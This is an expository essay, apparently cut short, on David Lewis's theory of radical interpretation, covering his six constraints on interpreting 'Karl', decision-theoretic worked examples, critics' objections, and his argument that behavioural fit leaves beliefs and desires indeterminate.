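# David Lewis's theory of radical interpretation and the role of natural properties in fixing beliefs, desires and meanings

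## What is the problem of radical interpretation?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a person believes, wants and means from the physical facts about that person alone. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator facing a completely unknown language. His student Donald Davidson turned this into a scenario about interpreting a speaker and named it radical interpretation. David Lewis (1941–2001), who also studied under Quine, used the same scenario to ask how beliefs, desires and meanings fit into a physical world.

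In 1974, Lewis answered the problem of radical interpretation by listing conditions that any correct interpretation of a person must meet. In 1983, he added a presumption in favour of natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. This presumption makes sense only as a reply to a difficulty in the original problem.

### Karl and the four bodies of fact

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, introduces a man named Karl. At the outset the interpreter knows nothing about Karl's mind or language and knows him only as a physical system. Of that kind of knowledge, though, the interpreter has all that anyone could use. Lewis sorts the facts under four letters:

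- P is the whole physical truth about Karl: how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what causes what in him. It also covers what would have happened to him in other circumstances.
- Ao is the list of Karl's attitudes (his beliefs and desires) as we would express them in our language.
- Ak is the list of the same attitudes as Karl would express them in his.
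- M is the meanings of Karl's expressions. The main part of M is the truth conditions of his sentences, that is, the circumstances in which each sentence would be true. M also includes a grammar that builds those sentences out of words.

The problem is to start with P and solve for Ao, Ak and M.

Lewis keeps two lists of Karl's attitudes because an interpreter could know one without knowing the other. An interpreter might know that Karl accepts Lewis's example sentence, "ownsnay isyay itewhay", without knowing what it means, or know that Karl believes snow is white without knowing how he would say so. M connects the two lists. Davidson's version of the problem starts with part of Ak, while Lewis's starts with only P.

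Each entry in Ao and Ak specifies a time, and also a degree, because Karl can believe or desire some things more strongly than others. Lewis includes only beliefs and desires because he hopes the other attitudes will turn out to be patterns of these two.

### How the facts determine the facts

Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?" He means "determine" in the sense in which the position of the pieces on a chessboard determines whether the king is in checkmate, whether or not either player has noticed, rather than the sense in which a detective determines who broke a window. He wants to know what makes it so that Karl believes one thing and wants another. Philosophers call such a question constitutive, because the answer states what having a belief consists in. Lewis is not offering a procedure for getting to know people, and nobody will ever possess P for a real person.

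Lewis imagines a "mighty knower" who knows all of P, applies the right constraints and works out everything else. The figure dramatises the problem, and Lewis says it is optional. Real interpreters have poor memories and know only scraps of P, but these limits don't affect what settles the facts. For the same reason, Lewis's account can stand even though the calculation would be far too long for anyone to carry out.

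The question does presuppose that P settles the rest, to whatever extent anything does. Lewis calls this presupposition a minimal materialism. There cannot be two Karls exactly alike in P who differ in what they believe, desire or mean. It is minimal for two reasons. If astral bodies or psychic fields turn out to exist and to interact with Karl, their physics goes into P along with everything else. And even if the physical facts fix the mental ones, it does not follow that anyone could state the mental facts in the language of physics. (Lewis thought one could, but he did not need it here.)

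Twenty years later Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, illustrated the relation with a grid of a million tiny spots, each light or dark, that together form a picture. The picture and its features are real, but none of its features could change unless some spot changed. In this sense the picture supervenes on the spots, and Lewis held that the mind supervenes on the physical world in the same way. Supervenience is compatible with vagueness, because if it is unsettled whether Karl loves his neighbour, it is equally unsettled whether his physical duplicate does. A dualist who believes that physical duplicates could differ in mind will reject the premise, and the 1974 paper contains no argument meant to persuade such a dualist.

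### Common sense as the source of the constraints

The words "belief" and "desire" do not occur in P, so something has to connect the physical description with the mental one. For Lewis the connection is common-sense psychology, the shared understanding that people use to explain and predict one another. One of its platitudes is that someone who wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen will tend, other things being equal, to go there. Lewis treats all such platitudes together as a theory, and he thinks this theory defines its own terms.

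Scientific theories do the same. In *Naming the Colours* Lewis uses the example of "entropy". Suppose thermodynamics introduces the word without an earlier definition and attaches a long description to it. One can then split the theory into a factual claim that some quantity fits the description, or nearly does, and a decision to call that quantity "entropy" if it exists.

Common-sense psychology splits in the same way. Its definitional part is that something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the principles of the theory. Its factual part is that nearly every human being has such a system, though Karl might have no beliefs at all. Because conformity is part of the definition, Lewis can use the principles (he lists six in 1974) as constraints on interpretation and not merely as useful evidence. He keeps specialist science out of them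 for the same reason. Belief and desire are everyone's concepts, and a definition built on laboratory findings would define something else.

*Reduction of Mind* gives Lewis's general method for defining mental states. Common-sense psychology associates each mental state with a typical causal role, which consists of what tends to cause the state and what the state tends to cause. Pain is then whatever state typically plays the pain role. These definitions threaten to be circular, because the role of a desire involves beliefs and the role of a belief involves desires. Lewis avoids this by defining all the mental terms at once, as names for whichever set of states jointly plays the whole set of roles. A term can name a state that fits its role imperfectly but closely enough, though if nothing comes near to fitting, the term refers to nothing.

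This view is known as analytic functionalism, although Lewis said he did not know whether he was a functionalist, given how much people disagreed about the word. The role a state typically plays in creatures of Karl's kind determines which belief or desire it is, and Karl may be atypical. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes Lewis's example, in which Karl might believe himself a fool and desire fame even though the best interpretation of Karl in isolation would give him neither attitude. He has them because he is in the inner states that play those roles in other people. For this reason, Lewis came to regard the 1974 paper as too behaviouristic and too focused on the individual.

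Commentators still disagree about how seriously to take the interpreter in Lewis's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *David Lewis* says the theory's core idea is that a person's states have their contents because a good interpreter would assign them. Elliott objects that for Lewis the principles of interpretation are a framing device, a stylised way of writing down the causal roles. The evidence favours Elliott on this point, since Lewis treated the interpreter as optional even in 1974.

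### What it is for a state to have a content

The content of a belief is what the person believes, for instance that it will rain. Lewis held that we assign a content to a mental state to keep track of its causes and effects. This reverses the order of explanation in a common view, on which a belief is something like a sentence stored in the head and affects behaviour partly because of what the sentence represents.

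Elliott explains this by comparing contents to the numbers on a temperature scale, a comparison he traces to a letter Lewis wrote in 1977. Some temperatures are hotter than others, and some lie between two others. Numbers stand in similar relations, so we can label each temperature with a number and reason about heat by doing arithmetic. We use the number 40 to represent the temperature of a bath, but the temperature does not represent the number. In the same way, belief states are probably patterns of connection among brain cells, and contents are the labels we give them according to their place in the causal network. If one of Karl's states leads to more coffee-seeking than another, its label should, other things being equal, assign a higher value to his getting coffee.

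Ordinary belief reports often label beliefs more loosely than Lewis's theory does. Suppose Karl sees someone sneaking through the shadows and cannot tell that it is Bernard. The label that best captures Karl's behaviour is that the person in front of him is sneaking about, yet an onlooker may truthfully report that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about. Lewis's theory concerns the labels that track causal roles, and he did not expect to find them by looking at everyday speech.

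### The vocabulary of belief and choice

Lewis borrowed the tools of decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to label states this finely. We can introduce these tools with a simple example, Karl deciding at breakfast whether to take an umbrella.

A possible world is a complete way things might be, down to the last detail. In some worlds it rains on Karl today and in others it stays dry. A proposition is a set of worlds: the proposition that it rains today is the set of all worlds in which it does. Karl's degrees of belief are probabilities spread over the worlds, and his degree of belief in a proposition is the total for the worlds in its set. Lewis later wrote C for this function. Suppose that before Karl looks out of the window, C comes to this:

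| | Rain today | Dry today |
|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds at breakfast | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Clear sky at breakfast | 0.06 | 0.54 |

His degree of belief in rain is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. Then he looks out and sees dark clouds. Updating on evidence means discarding the worlds that the evidence rules out and scaling up the rest so that they again add up to 1. For a hypothesis h and evidence e the rule is

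C(h given e) = C(h and e) / C(e).

For rain given clouds this comes to 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60.

A second function, V, represents Karl's values by giving each world a desirability score. Suppose he scores a world 6 if he carries the umbrella, whatever the weather, 10 if he walks without it on a dry day, and 0 if the rain soaks him. The expected utility of an action is the average score of the worlds in which he performs it, weighted by how probable he thinks each one is, given the action and his evidence. Assume that his choice has no bearing on the weather. Before he looks out, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 0 = 7, against 6 for taking it. After he sees the clouds, the expected utility of leaving it drops to 0.40 × 10 = 4, so he takes it. The change in his beliefs has changed what he wants to do, although his basic values are the same.

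The zero and unit of the desirability scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so doubling every score would not change Karl's choices.

Lewis argued that decision theory, without the frills, only systematises platitudes about belief, preference and choice that everyone already accepts. In passages that Elliott collects, Lewis calls it unlikely that any real person could store the theory's functions, which are so rich in information, and he credits people only with an imperfect rationality that comes near enough. In 1979, he changed the theory to spread probabilities over possible individuals instead of possible worlds, so that it could deal with beliefs a person has about himself.

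In radical interpretation, we use Karl's movements and everything else in P to work out his C and V. This reverses an ordinary decision problem, in which we start with C and V and work out an action.

### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Suppose a neighbour sees Karl leave with the umbrella. Karl may expect rain, or he may be returning the umbrella to a friend. This is a case of underdetermination, because what the neighbour has seen does not show which story is true, though one of them may well be. It would be a case of indeterminacy if all of P, together with every correct principle of interpretation, still allowed both stories. Then no fact about Karl would make one of them right, so there would be nothing that the neighbour had failed to find out.

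Quine argued that translation is indeterminate. He imagined a translator who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might equally mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. Noam Chomsky replied that this was only the underdetermination found in every science. Physicists also have rival theories that fit the same data, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that indeterminacy is different from underdetermination, because rival translations would remain even after we settled on one theory of nature and let it fix every physical truth. Since the physical facts don't determine which translation is correct, he concluded that there is no fact about which one is.

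Lewis accepts that conditional, which is his own minimal materialism. He disagrees with Quine about how much the physical facts settle. Quine allows only a speaker's dispositions to assent to or dissent from sentences to bear on translation. Lewis's P includes the speaker's entire physical nature and history, and his constraints cover all of Karl's behaviour, spoken or not.

Davidson thought the remaining indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison holds where we can convert one interpretation into the other by a rule. It is much less reassuring if Karl wants to stay dry on one interpretation and wants to get wet on the other.

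Lewis conceded some indeterminacy in 1974. The truth conditions of whole sentences may not determine how the sentences divide into words, or what each word contributes. People's beliefs and desires are also sometimes too muddled for any interpretation to satisfy every constraint, and several compromises do equally well; he mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations might both satisfy every constraint perfectly and yet disagree about what Karl believes or desires, or about the truth conditions of his sentences. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, Lewis wrote, the proof would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

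Lewis called this a credo, and it is more a commitment than an argument. Taken alone, it would let him answer any proof of indeterminacy by inventing a new constraint. But on his account, a new constraint has to be something people already tacitly rely on when they make sense of one another, so he could not add a rule only to secure a unique answer.

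## What constraints does Lewis impose, and how do they work together?

Lewis lists six principles that a correct account of Ao, Ak and M must satisfy. He warns that they overlap, that some may be redundant, and that he may have missed important ones.

| Principle | What it restricts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Ao and P | Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for his behaviour |
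| Charity | Ao alone, or Ao and P | Karl believes and desires what he ought to |
| Manifestation | P and Ak, and slightly Ao | What Karl is disposed to say shows what he believes |
| Truthfulness | Ao and M | Karl tries to speak truly and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | M alone | A finite set of rules yields the truth conditions of Karl's sentences |
| Triangle | Ao, M and Ak | Karl's attitudes are the same in his language and in ours |

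Only Rationalization, Charity and Manifestation directly connect the physical facts (P) to what Karl believes, wants and means, so they matter most in explaining how P settles these.

### Rationalization

Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires in Ao must give Karl good reasons for what he does. If P includes the fact that his arm goes up at a certain time, Ao must contain beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up then.

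Lewis hoped to state this principle in terms of decision theory. Karl has a set of ways he might behave at a given moment, exactly one of which will happen, and Ao determines the expected utility of each. What Karl does, according to P, must have the highest expected utility or tie for the highest. His attitudes must also be coherent enough for the comparison to make sense. In 1974 the principle covered only what Karl actually does, and the 1983 model extended it to what he would do given a different history of evidence.

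Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean raw behaviour. P describes how Karl's fingers move and how hard they press, but not that he is signing a cheque, because a movement counts as signing partly because of what the person intends. An interpreter who started from the fact that Karl signed a cheque would already be assuming part of what interpretation is supposed to work out. Lewis also allows a version of the principle, closer to Davidson's, that applies to intentional actions, but the interpreter then has to infer those actions from P and Ao together.

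### Charity

The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which we can judge only by our own standards. Lewis anticipates the objection that such judgments are just our opinion, and asks in reply whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold.

A crude version of the principle has the interpreter give Karl our own beliefs and desires, so far as the other constraints allow. Lewis quotes Davidson, who hoped to find the speaker consistent, with true beliefs and good desires, as judged by our standards.

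The crude version of charity goes wrong when Karl's life has been different from ours. Suppose his watch stopped at eight, and he looks at it an hour later. We know that it is nine, but he has had no experience that would show him this, so we should not credit him with our belief. Lewis thinks we should ascribe to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training.

The improved version therefore requires a shared way of forming beliefs and shared basic values. There must be some inductive method I and some system of basic values V for which the following holds, at least approximately:

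our evidence → (by I) → our beliefs → (by V) → our desires

Karl's evidence → (by I) → Karl's beliefs → (by V) → Karl's desires

An inductive method is a policy for forming beliefs in response to evidence. Basic values are what a person wants for its own sake, and together with his beliefs they produce his other desires. Suppose someone Karl trusts has told him that his medicine is poison. We want him to drink it, but he wants to pour it away. Under the crude version, this disagreement counts against the interpretation. Under the improved version it does not, because we and Karl both value his health, and his evidence explains why he wants something different.

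Lewis stresses the word "approximately". Karl's training affects his inductive method and his basic values as well as his evidence, so he may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. We don't know from common sense exactly how training affects people, so Lewis leaves its effects out of the principle and advises against applying it too strictly.

Elliott infers from Lewis's other writings that the shared method would be close to the rule Karl used to update his probabilities when he saw dark clouds. People who follow this rule can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different probabilities. So Charity must also limit what Karl finds plausible before he has any evidence.

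### Manifestation

The Manifestation Principle concerns Karl's beliefs as he would express them in his own language. The sentences he could be brought to utter should normally express things he firmly believes, so that an interpreter can infer the beliefs in Ak from the dispositions to speak in P. The exception is when Karl has a special reason to deceive people or keep a secret. Whether he has such a reason depends on his other attitudes, so the principle also slightly involves Ao.

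The principle covers only beliefs. Lewis thought there should be a companion principle for desires, but he could not quite see how to state it and did not explain why. One likely reason is that sincere statements reflect a person's beliefs fairly directly, while people leave many of their desires unspoken and usually ask only for what they think the listener might give them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes desires in its version of the principle, which goes beyond what Lewis wrote.

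### Truthfulness, Generativity and the Triangle

The Principle of Truthfulness draws on Lewis's earlier theory of convention, in which speakers of a language try to be truthful in it and expect the same of one another. In Lewis's example, M makes the sentence "Ionlay!" true when a lion is present. Ao should then give Karl a desire not to utter the sentence unless a lion is present and, when he hears it, a belief that one is. Karl should also believe that his conversation partners share this desire, respond to the sentence as he does, and expect all this of him, or at least don't expect otherwise.

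The Principle of Generativity applies to M alone. Karl can produce far more sentences than anyone could list, so the truth conditions M assigns them must follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones.

The Triangle Principle requires the two lists of attitudes to match. If M gives "ownsnay isyay itewhay" the truth condition that snow is white, and Ao assigns Karl a 0.9 degree of belief that snow is white, then Ak must assign him the same degree of belief in what the sentence expresses. The same applies to his desires.

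### Three methods

Lewis compares three ways of getting from P to everything else. Method 1 borrows as much as possible from Davidson, who takes as given which sentences the speaker believes and then works out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together. To reach that starting point from P, an interpreter would proceed as follows:

1. Make a first guess at Ao, using Charity.
2. Use Manifestation to read the beliefs in Ak off Karl's dispositions to speak, ignoring cases where the first guess gives him a reason to deceive.
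3. Revise the beliefs in Ao and fill in M at the same time, satisfying the Triangle Principle and balancing Charity against Generativity.
4. Use Rationalization and all of Karl's behaviour to revise the desires in Ao, then use the Triangle Principle to fill in the desires in Ak.
5. Check whether the revised Ao would have changed the result of step 2. If so, go back to step 2, and continue until nothing changes.

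Lewis doubts that this method is adequate. It does not use Truthfulness, and it applies Rationalization to Karl's desires but not to his beliefs, so it relies too heavily on what Karl says as a guide to what he believes. An example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain Davidson illustrates the danger. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and have a true belief about emeralds, or mean blue and have a false one. Davidson thought the interpreter could find nothing in the world to settle which was right. Lewis suspects that, taken alone, Davidson's problem might be badly indeterminate, even if the full problem has a fairly determinate answer.

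Lewis was inclined to favour Method 2, which works in nearly the opposite order:

1. Fill in all of Ao from P, using Rationalization and Charity. Karl's speech gets no special attention and counts as more behaviour for his attitudes to explain.
2. Fill in M from the attitudes that concern speech, using Truthfulness, and satisfy Generativity as well as possible.
3. Fill in Ak from Ao and M, using the Triangle Principle.

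This method uses the principles that Method 1 leaves out, without having to solve for belief and meaning together. If the speaker picks out an emerald whenever she wants something that matches the lawn, then even before we ask what she means by "blue", we have a reason to think she believes emeralds are green.

Once an interpreter has completed the three steps, the Manifestation Principle is redundant, because the other principles already guarantee it. By Rationalization, Karl utters a sentence only when his attitudes give him good reason to. By Truthfulness, he normally wants to utter it only if its truth condition holds. So he is normally disposed to utter only sentences whose truth conditions he believes to hold, and by the Triangle Principle, Ak expresses those beliefs in the same sentences.

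Method 2 works only if an interpreter can settle Karl's attitudes before his meanings without losing information. Lewis hoped this was possible but did not prove it. If he was wrong, we can fall back on Method 3 and look for values of Ao, Ak and M that satisfy all six principles at once, or balance them as well as possible. Lewis thought this would not be a serious problem, since his imaginary knower could try every complete solution.

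### Karl's arm goes up

Suppose Karl is sitting in a lecture room when his arm goes up. On one interpretation, he wants the lecturer to call on him and is 90 per cent sure that raising his arm will achieve this. On another, he wants to touch the ceiling and is 90 per cent sure that raising his arm will achieve that. If the desired result has a utility of 10, the effort of lifting his arm has a utility of −1, and he sees no chance of success with his arm down, then on both interpretations the expected utility of raising his arm is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against 0 for leaving it down. Rationalization, applied to this movement alone, therefore does not favour either interpretation.

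Charity counts against the second interpretation, on which Karl raises his arm to touch the ceiling. According to P, light has reached his eyes from a ceiling two metres above his fingertips, and he has spent years in rooms where people raised their hands and lecturers turned to them. Given that history, our own inductive method would assign a high probability to his getting the lecturer's attention and almost none to his touching the ceiling. Suppose it assigns the latter 0.001. The second interpretation can then explain the movement only if Karl's desire to touch the ceiling has a score v such that 0.001 × v − 1 exceeds 0, so v must be above 1,000. He would have to want to touch the ceiling more than a thousand times as much as he minds lifting his arm. Such a strong desire is hard to square with shared basic values, and it would have led him to use a more effective means, such as a ladder.

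Once we have Ao, we can describe the movement as Karl volunteering to speak. The lecturer asks for an example of a truth, and Karl makes the sounds "ownsnay isyay itewhay". Suppose that, according to Ao, Karl also wants to make these sounds only if snow is white, and thinks that his listeners follow the same policy. By Truthfulness, M then gives the sentence the truth condition that snow is white. Generativity favours a grammar in which "ownsnay" makes the same contribution to this sentence as to his sentences about skiing. If Karl believes to degree 0.99 that snow is white, according to Ao, then the Triangle Principle requires Ak to include the sentence with the same degree.

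### Could any behaviour satisfy the principles?

Only Charity ruled out the ceiling interpretation, and some critics doubt that Charity and Rationalization together rule out enough. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that any behaviour would trivially confirm the two constraints. Whatever Karl does, we can suppose that he had some hidden desire that his action efficiently satisfied, but this only redescribes his behaviour and doesn't help us understand it.

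Piper presents this as one side of a dilemma. If we read the principles strictly, they are false of real people. Neurosis, weakness of will and impulsive behaviour are evidence against Rationalization, and widespread xenophobia is evidence that people do not all share a set of basic values. If we weaken the principles enough to accommodate these facts, they exclude almost nothing.

Piper is right about Rationalization taken alone. Elliott discusses a case from J. R. G. Williams in which a person is always certain that her only option is whatever she in fact does. When someone considers only one option available, that option automatically has the highest expected utility, so this interpretation fits any behaviour. Elliott replies that nobody who started with reasonable beliefs and had an ordinary life's evidence would end up with such beliefs, so constraints of the kind that Charity provides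 will normally exclude the interpretation.

It may also be that no interpretation satisfies both principles. If Karl's limbs jerked about at random, we could find a reason for every jerk only by giving him beliefs unconnected with his evidence, or bizarre desires, and charity counts against both. If no interpretation comes close to satisfying the principles, then on Lewis's definition Karl has no beliefs or desires.

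Piper's criticism of Charity is harder to answer. The improved version requires only that some common inductive method exist, which is very easy to satisfy if any rule for getting from evidence to beliefs counts as a method. Karl's life history differs from ours, so we could always devise an artificial rule that produces our beliefs from our history and whatever beliefs we choose from his. Lewis must mean methods we would recognise as reasonable, but in 1974 he says little about which those are. He also doesn't say how far a stranger's basic values may differ from ours before the match stops being approximate. Much of the principle's content therefore comes from judgements about reasonableness that Lewis leaves unstated.

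### How rational does Karl have to be?

Another objection is that the principles make Karl too rational. Read literally, Rationalization implies that he maximises expected utility whenever he moves. Several philosophers have taken Lewis to mean that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person as rational as possible, a reading Elliott calls a myth.

Suppose Karl has lost his keys and is searching the same pocket for the fourth time. An interpreter trying to make Karl as rational as possible might credit him with the belief that keys sometimes reappear in pockets. The common-sense interpretation is that he is flustered. Since Lewis's principles are meant to capture common sense, that interpretation should be preferred, even though it makes Karl less rational.

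Elliott supports this reading with Lewis's letters. In 1968 Lewis wrote that ideal rationality would take enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so people cut corners. In 1993 he described common-sense psychology as first distinguishing more rational behaviour from less, and then predicting "a certain modicum of rationality". *Reduction of Mind* sets the same modest standard for having beliefs and desires at all.

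The critics have some excuse, because the 1974 paper is one of only two places Elliott could find where Lewis used decision theory to describe the attitudes without adding that it idealises. But even there, Lewis asks only that Karl's attitudes be "coherent enough" and more or less conform to the principles. Neither Lewis nor Elliott says precisely how much rationality is enough. Elliott doesn't regard this as a fault, since common sense is itself imprecise about unusual cases.

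### Karl's kind

Some people's mental states don't have their usual causes and effects at all. Lewis's 1974 paper ignored such people, but he dealt with them in a postscript to it in *Philosophical Papers, Volume I* (Lewis 1983). He later explained, in a passage that Elliott quotes, that the 1974 paper had begun as a conversation with Davidson and that he had granted too much as common ground.

In the postscript, Lewis compares Karl with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Suppose that a 58C in hardware state S has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. S counts as storing that number because of what it does in calculators of this model. If a defect in one machine gave S different effects, we would have no reason to interpret S this way if we examined that machine in isolation. But the machine is still a 58C, and when it is in state S it still has that number in register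 17.

For people, Lewis therefore assesses whole schemes of interpretation. A scheme is a rule that assigns attitudes and meanings to anyone of Karl's kind, given the person's total physical state at a moment. The best scheme is the one that conforms best to the principles overall, across different people, times and ways those people might have been. Karl believes, desires and means whatever this scheme assigns to him, even if it makes poor sense of him in particular. Suppose nerve damage makes Karl's arm drop whenever he is in the state that leads other people to raise theirs in lecture rooms. He still wants the lecturer to call on him. Elliott notes that Lewis had used the same idea in his first publication, in 1966, to explain how a totally paralysed person can be in pain.

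Lewis presents this as a compromise between the intuition that a mental state can occasionally lack its usual causes and effects and the intuition that Karl's state of mind should not depend on what happens inside other people. On Lewis's view, the state itself is inside Karl, but whether it is a desire for attention depends partly on the role it plays in others. Exceptions must be uncommon, because the usual cases fix the role. Lewis adds that human brains might differ so much that Karl's relevant kind contains only Karl and his possible counterparts. The correction would then make little difference.

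### What the principles leave open

Lewis concedes that his principles may not determine a single grammar for Karl's language, because only Generativity governs how Karl's sentences divide into words and what each word contributes, and more than one good grammar can produce the same truth conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Lewis's 1975 remark that we could give a tribe's language a good grammar in which "gavagai" applies to lasting rabbits, or one in which it applies to brief slices of rabbits, "and that's that".

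Imperfect compromises between the principles can also be equally good, as with the compulsive thief. One interpretation might satisfy Charity less well by giving him a strong desire for things he has no use for. Another might treat the thefts as something he has no good reason to do, which satisfies Rationalization less well. If neither is better, what he wants is indeterminate.

The 1983 postscript extends this to schemes. Several schemes may tie for best, or it may be unclear which of the kinds Karl belongs to, broader or narrower, is relevant. Lewis suggests that in such cases we can credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the leading schemes agree on or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns to him.

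Lewis's credo is that if two solutions satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about more than grammar, a constraint must be missing. This is consistent with the ties he allowed in 1983, because the credo covers only perfect solutions and tied schemes can all be imperfect. But it means that a critic could show the 1974 list to be incomplete by constructing a rival interpretation that meets every principle on it. In 1983 Lewis argued that fit with evidence and behaviour permits such rivals, and he responded by adding a presumption in favour of natural contents.

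## Why do evidence and behaviour leave beliefs and desires open?

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) sets language aside and asks how an interpreter could work out what Karl believes and wants. The interpreter knows the causal roles of Karl's inner states and has to give them contents that suit those roles. A state typically caused by round objects in front of Karl's eyes is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round, and a state that typically makes his hand go up is a good candidate for an intention to raise it. Lewis calls the rules that link contents to causal roles "principles of fit".

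He argues that these principles are too weak to settle what Karl thinks. An interpreter could misread both Karl's beliefs and his desires in ways that cancel out, and the resulting interpretation would match everything Karl does.

### The model

Lewis makes the argument with a simplified model in which an interpretation consists of two functions, C and V. C assigns each world a probability, and V assigns each world a desirability score.

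C holds the probabilities Karl starts with, before he has any evidence, so it represents his dispositions to form beliefs, not his current beliefs. To find what he believes after a stream of evidence E, we update C on E, as we did when he saw dark clouds. V represents his basic values, which stay the same as evidence comes in.

Lewis then defines two terms:

- C and V *rationalise* a behaviour B after evidence E if B has at least as high an expected utility as any alternative, given C updated on E.
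- C and V *fit* Karl if, for every possible stream of evidence E, receiving E would put him in a state that causes behaviour which C and V rationalise after E.

Unlike the 1974 Rationalization Principle, fit also requires an interpretation to make sense of what Karl would do after evidence that he never receives.

### Swapping worlds

Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Equivalent worlds can differ in any other way, such as in what happens on a planet Karl never hears about. We can sort all the worlds into classes of equivalent worlds.

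For each class k, let C(k) be the total probability of its worlds. Let V(k) be their average desirability, weighted by probability:

V(k) = [sum of C(w) × V(w) for every world w in k] / C(k).

The expected utility of a behaviour B after evidence E is then

[sum of C(k) × V(k)] / [sum of C(k)],

where both sums run over the classes in which Karl receives E and does B. No class is ever split between worlds where he receives E and worlds where he doesn't, because worlds in the same class match in his evidence. Updating on E therefore either discards a whole class or scales up all its worlds by the same factor, which leaves V(k) unchanged.

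The formula for expected utility contains C(k) and V(k) but not the probability or score of any single world. If two interpretations agree on C(k) and V(k) for every class, they give every behaviour the same expected utility after any evidence, so they fit Karl equally well. For example, we can swap the probabilities and scores of two worlds in the same class without affecting fit.

Suppose Karl can eat the apple in front of him or leave it. Far away, strangers he will never observe either fare well or suffer. Together these possibilities give four worlds. Karl's evidence is the same in all four, so only his behaviour divides them into two classes, one in which he eats the apple and one in which he doesn't. The table gives three interpretations of him.

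| | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap | Only V changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, strangers fare well | C = 0.4, V = 10 | C = 0.1, V = 0 | C = 0.4, V = 7.5 |
| Eats, strangers suffer | C = 0.1, V = 0 | C = 0.4, V = 10 | C = 0.1, V = 10 |
| Doesn't eat, strangers fare well | C = 0.4, V = 8 | C = 0.1, V = −2 | C = 0.4, V = 5 |
| Doesn't eat, strangers suffer | C = 0.1, V = −2 | C = 0.4, V = 8 | C = 0.1, V = 10 |
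| Expected utility of eating | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected utility of not eating | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the ordinary interpretation, the expected utility of eating the apple is (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8. The expected utility of not eating it is (0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × −2) / 0.5 = 6, so Karl eats the apple. He thinks the strangers are probably faring well, and he hopes they are.

The swap exchanges the two worlds within each class. Eating still has an expected utility of 8, compared with 6 for not eating, so Karl still eats the apple. But now he is 80 per cent sure that the strangers are suffering, and he wants them to suffer.

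### Misreading values alone

An interpreter who knew Karl's beliefs could still get his values wrong. In the last column of the table, C is the same as on the ordinary interpretation, so Karl is correctly taken to be 80 per cent sure that the strangers are faring well. The new scores for eating average 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8, and those for not eating average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. On this interpretation he still eats the apple, but he would prefer the strangers to suffer whether he eats it or not.

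There are infinitely many ways to do this, because fit requires only that the scores within each class have the right average, which gives us one equation for two unknown scores. If we give the world in which Karl eats and the strangers suffer a score of 1,000, we can restore the average of 8 by giving the world in which he eats and they fare well a score of −240. Anyone who tries to learn a person's values from his choices faces the same difficulty.

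In this small example, we would learn more from knowing V. If eating scores 10 when the strangers fare well and 0 when they suffer, an average of 8 requires a probability of 0.8 that they fare well. But a realistic class contains a vast number of worlds, and many probability distributions over them would produce the same average.

Giving Karl a chance to help the strangers may not reveal his attitude to them. Suppose he receives a letter about a distant famine and sends money. On the ordinary interpretation, he wants the victims to have food, and he is 90 per cent sure that they will if he sends the money and 10 per cent sure if he keeps it. If their having food is worth 10 to him and the money is worth 1, sending it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against 0.1 × 10 = 1 for keeping it.

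After a swap, Karl wants the victims to go hungry. He is 90 per cent sure that they will go hungry if he sends the money and 10 per cent sure that they will if he keeps it. The expected utilities of sending and keeping the money are again 8 and 1. A photograph of the victims eating would not show which beliefs and desires he has, since he could receive the same photograph in a world where someone had faked it.

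### How far the misreading can go

The same method produces much stranger interpretations. Lewis observes that any decent world is equivalent to worlds in which everything Karl doesn't observe is horrendously nasty, and to counterinductive worlds, where the patterns in Karl's experience break down everywhere else. In a counterinductive world, bread might nourish everyone Karl meets but poison everyone else. By swapping equivalent worlds, we can interpret Karl as expecting this, wanting it, or both.

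Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, calls this problem the bubble puzzle. He imagines Karl looking at a seesaw with a pile of banknotes on the far end. Karl hits the near end to send the notes flying up so he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in a normal world. Alternatively, he may believe that things behave normally only inside a bubble extending a few hundred miles around him, and want to be rich in a world like that. Either would explain why he hits the seesaw. In a more extreme version, Karl believes there is only empty space outside the bubble.

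If fit were the only constraint, there would be no fact about whether Karl ever thinks about distant stars rather than a local region where everything looks as if there were distant stars. This indeterminacy is far more radical than the ordinary kind, such as the muddled desires of Lewis's compulsive thief.

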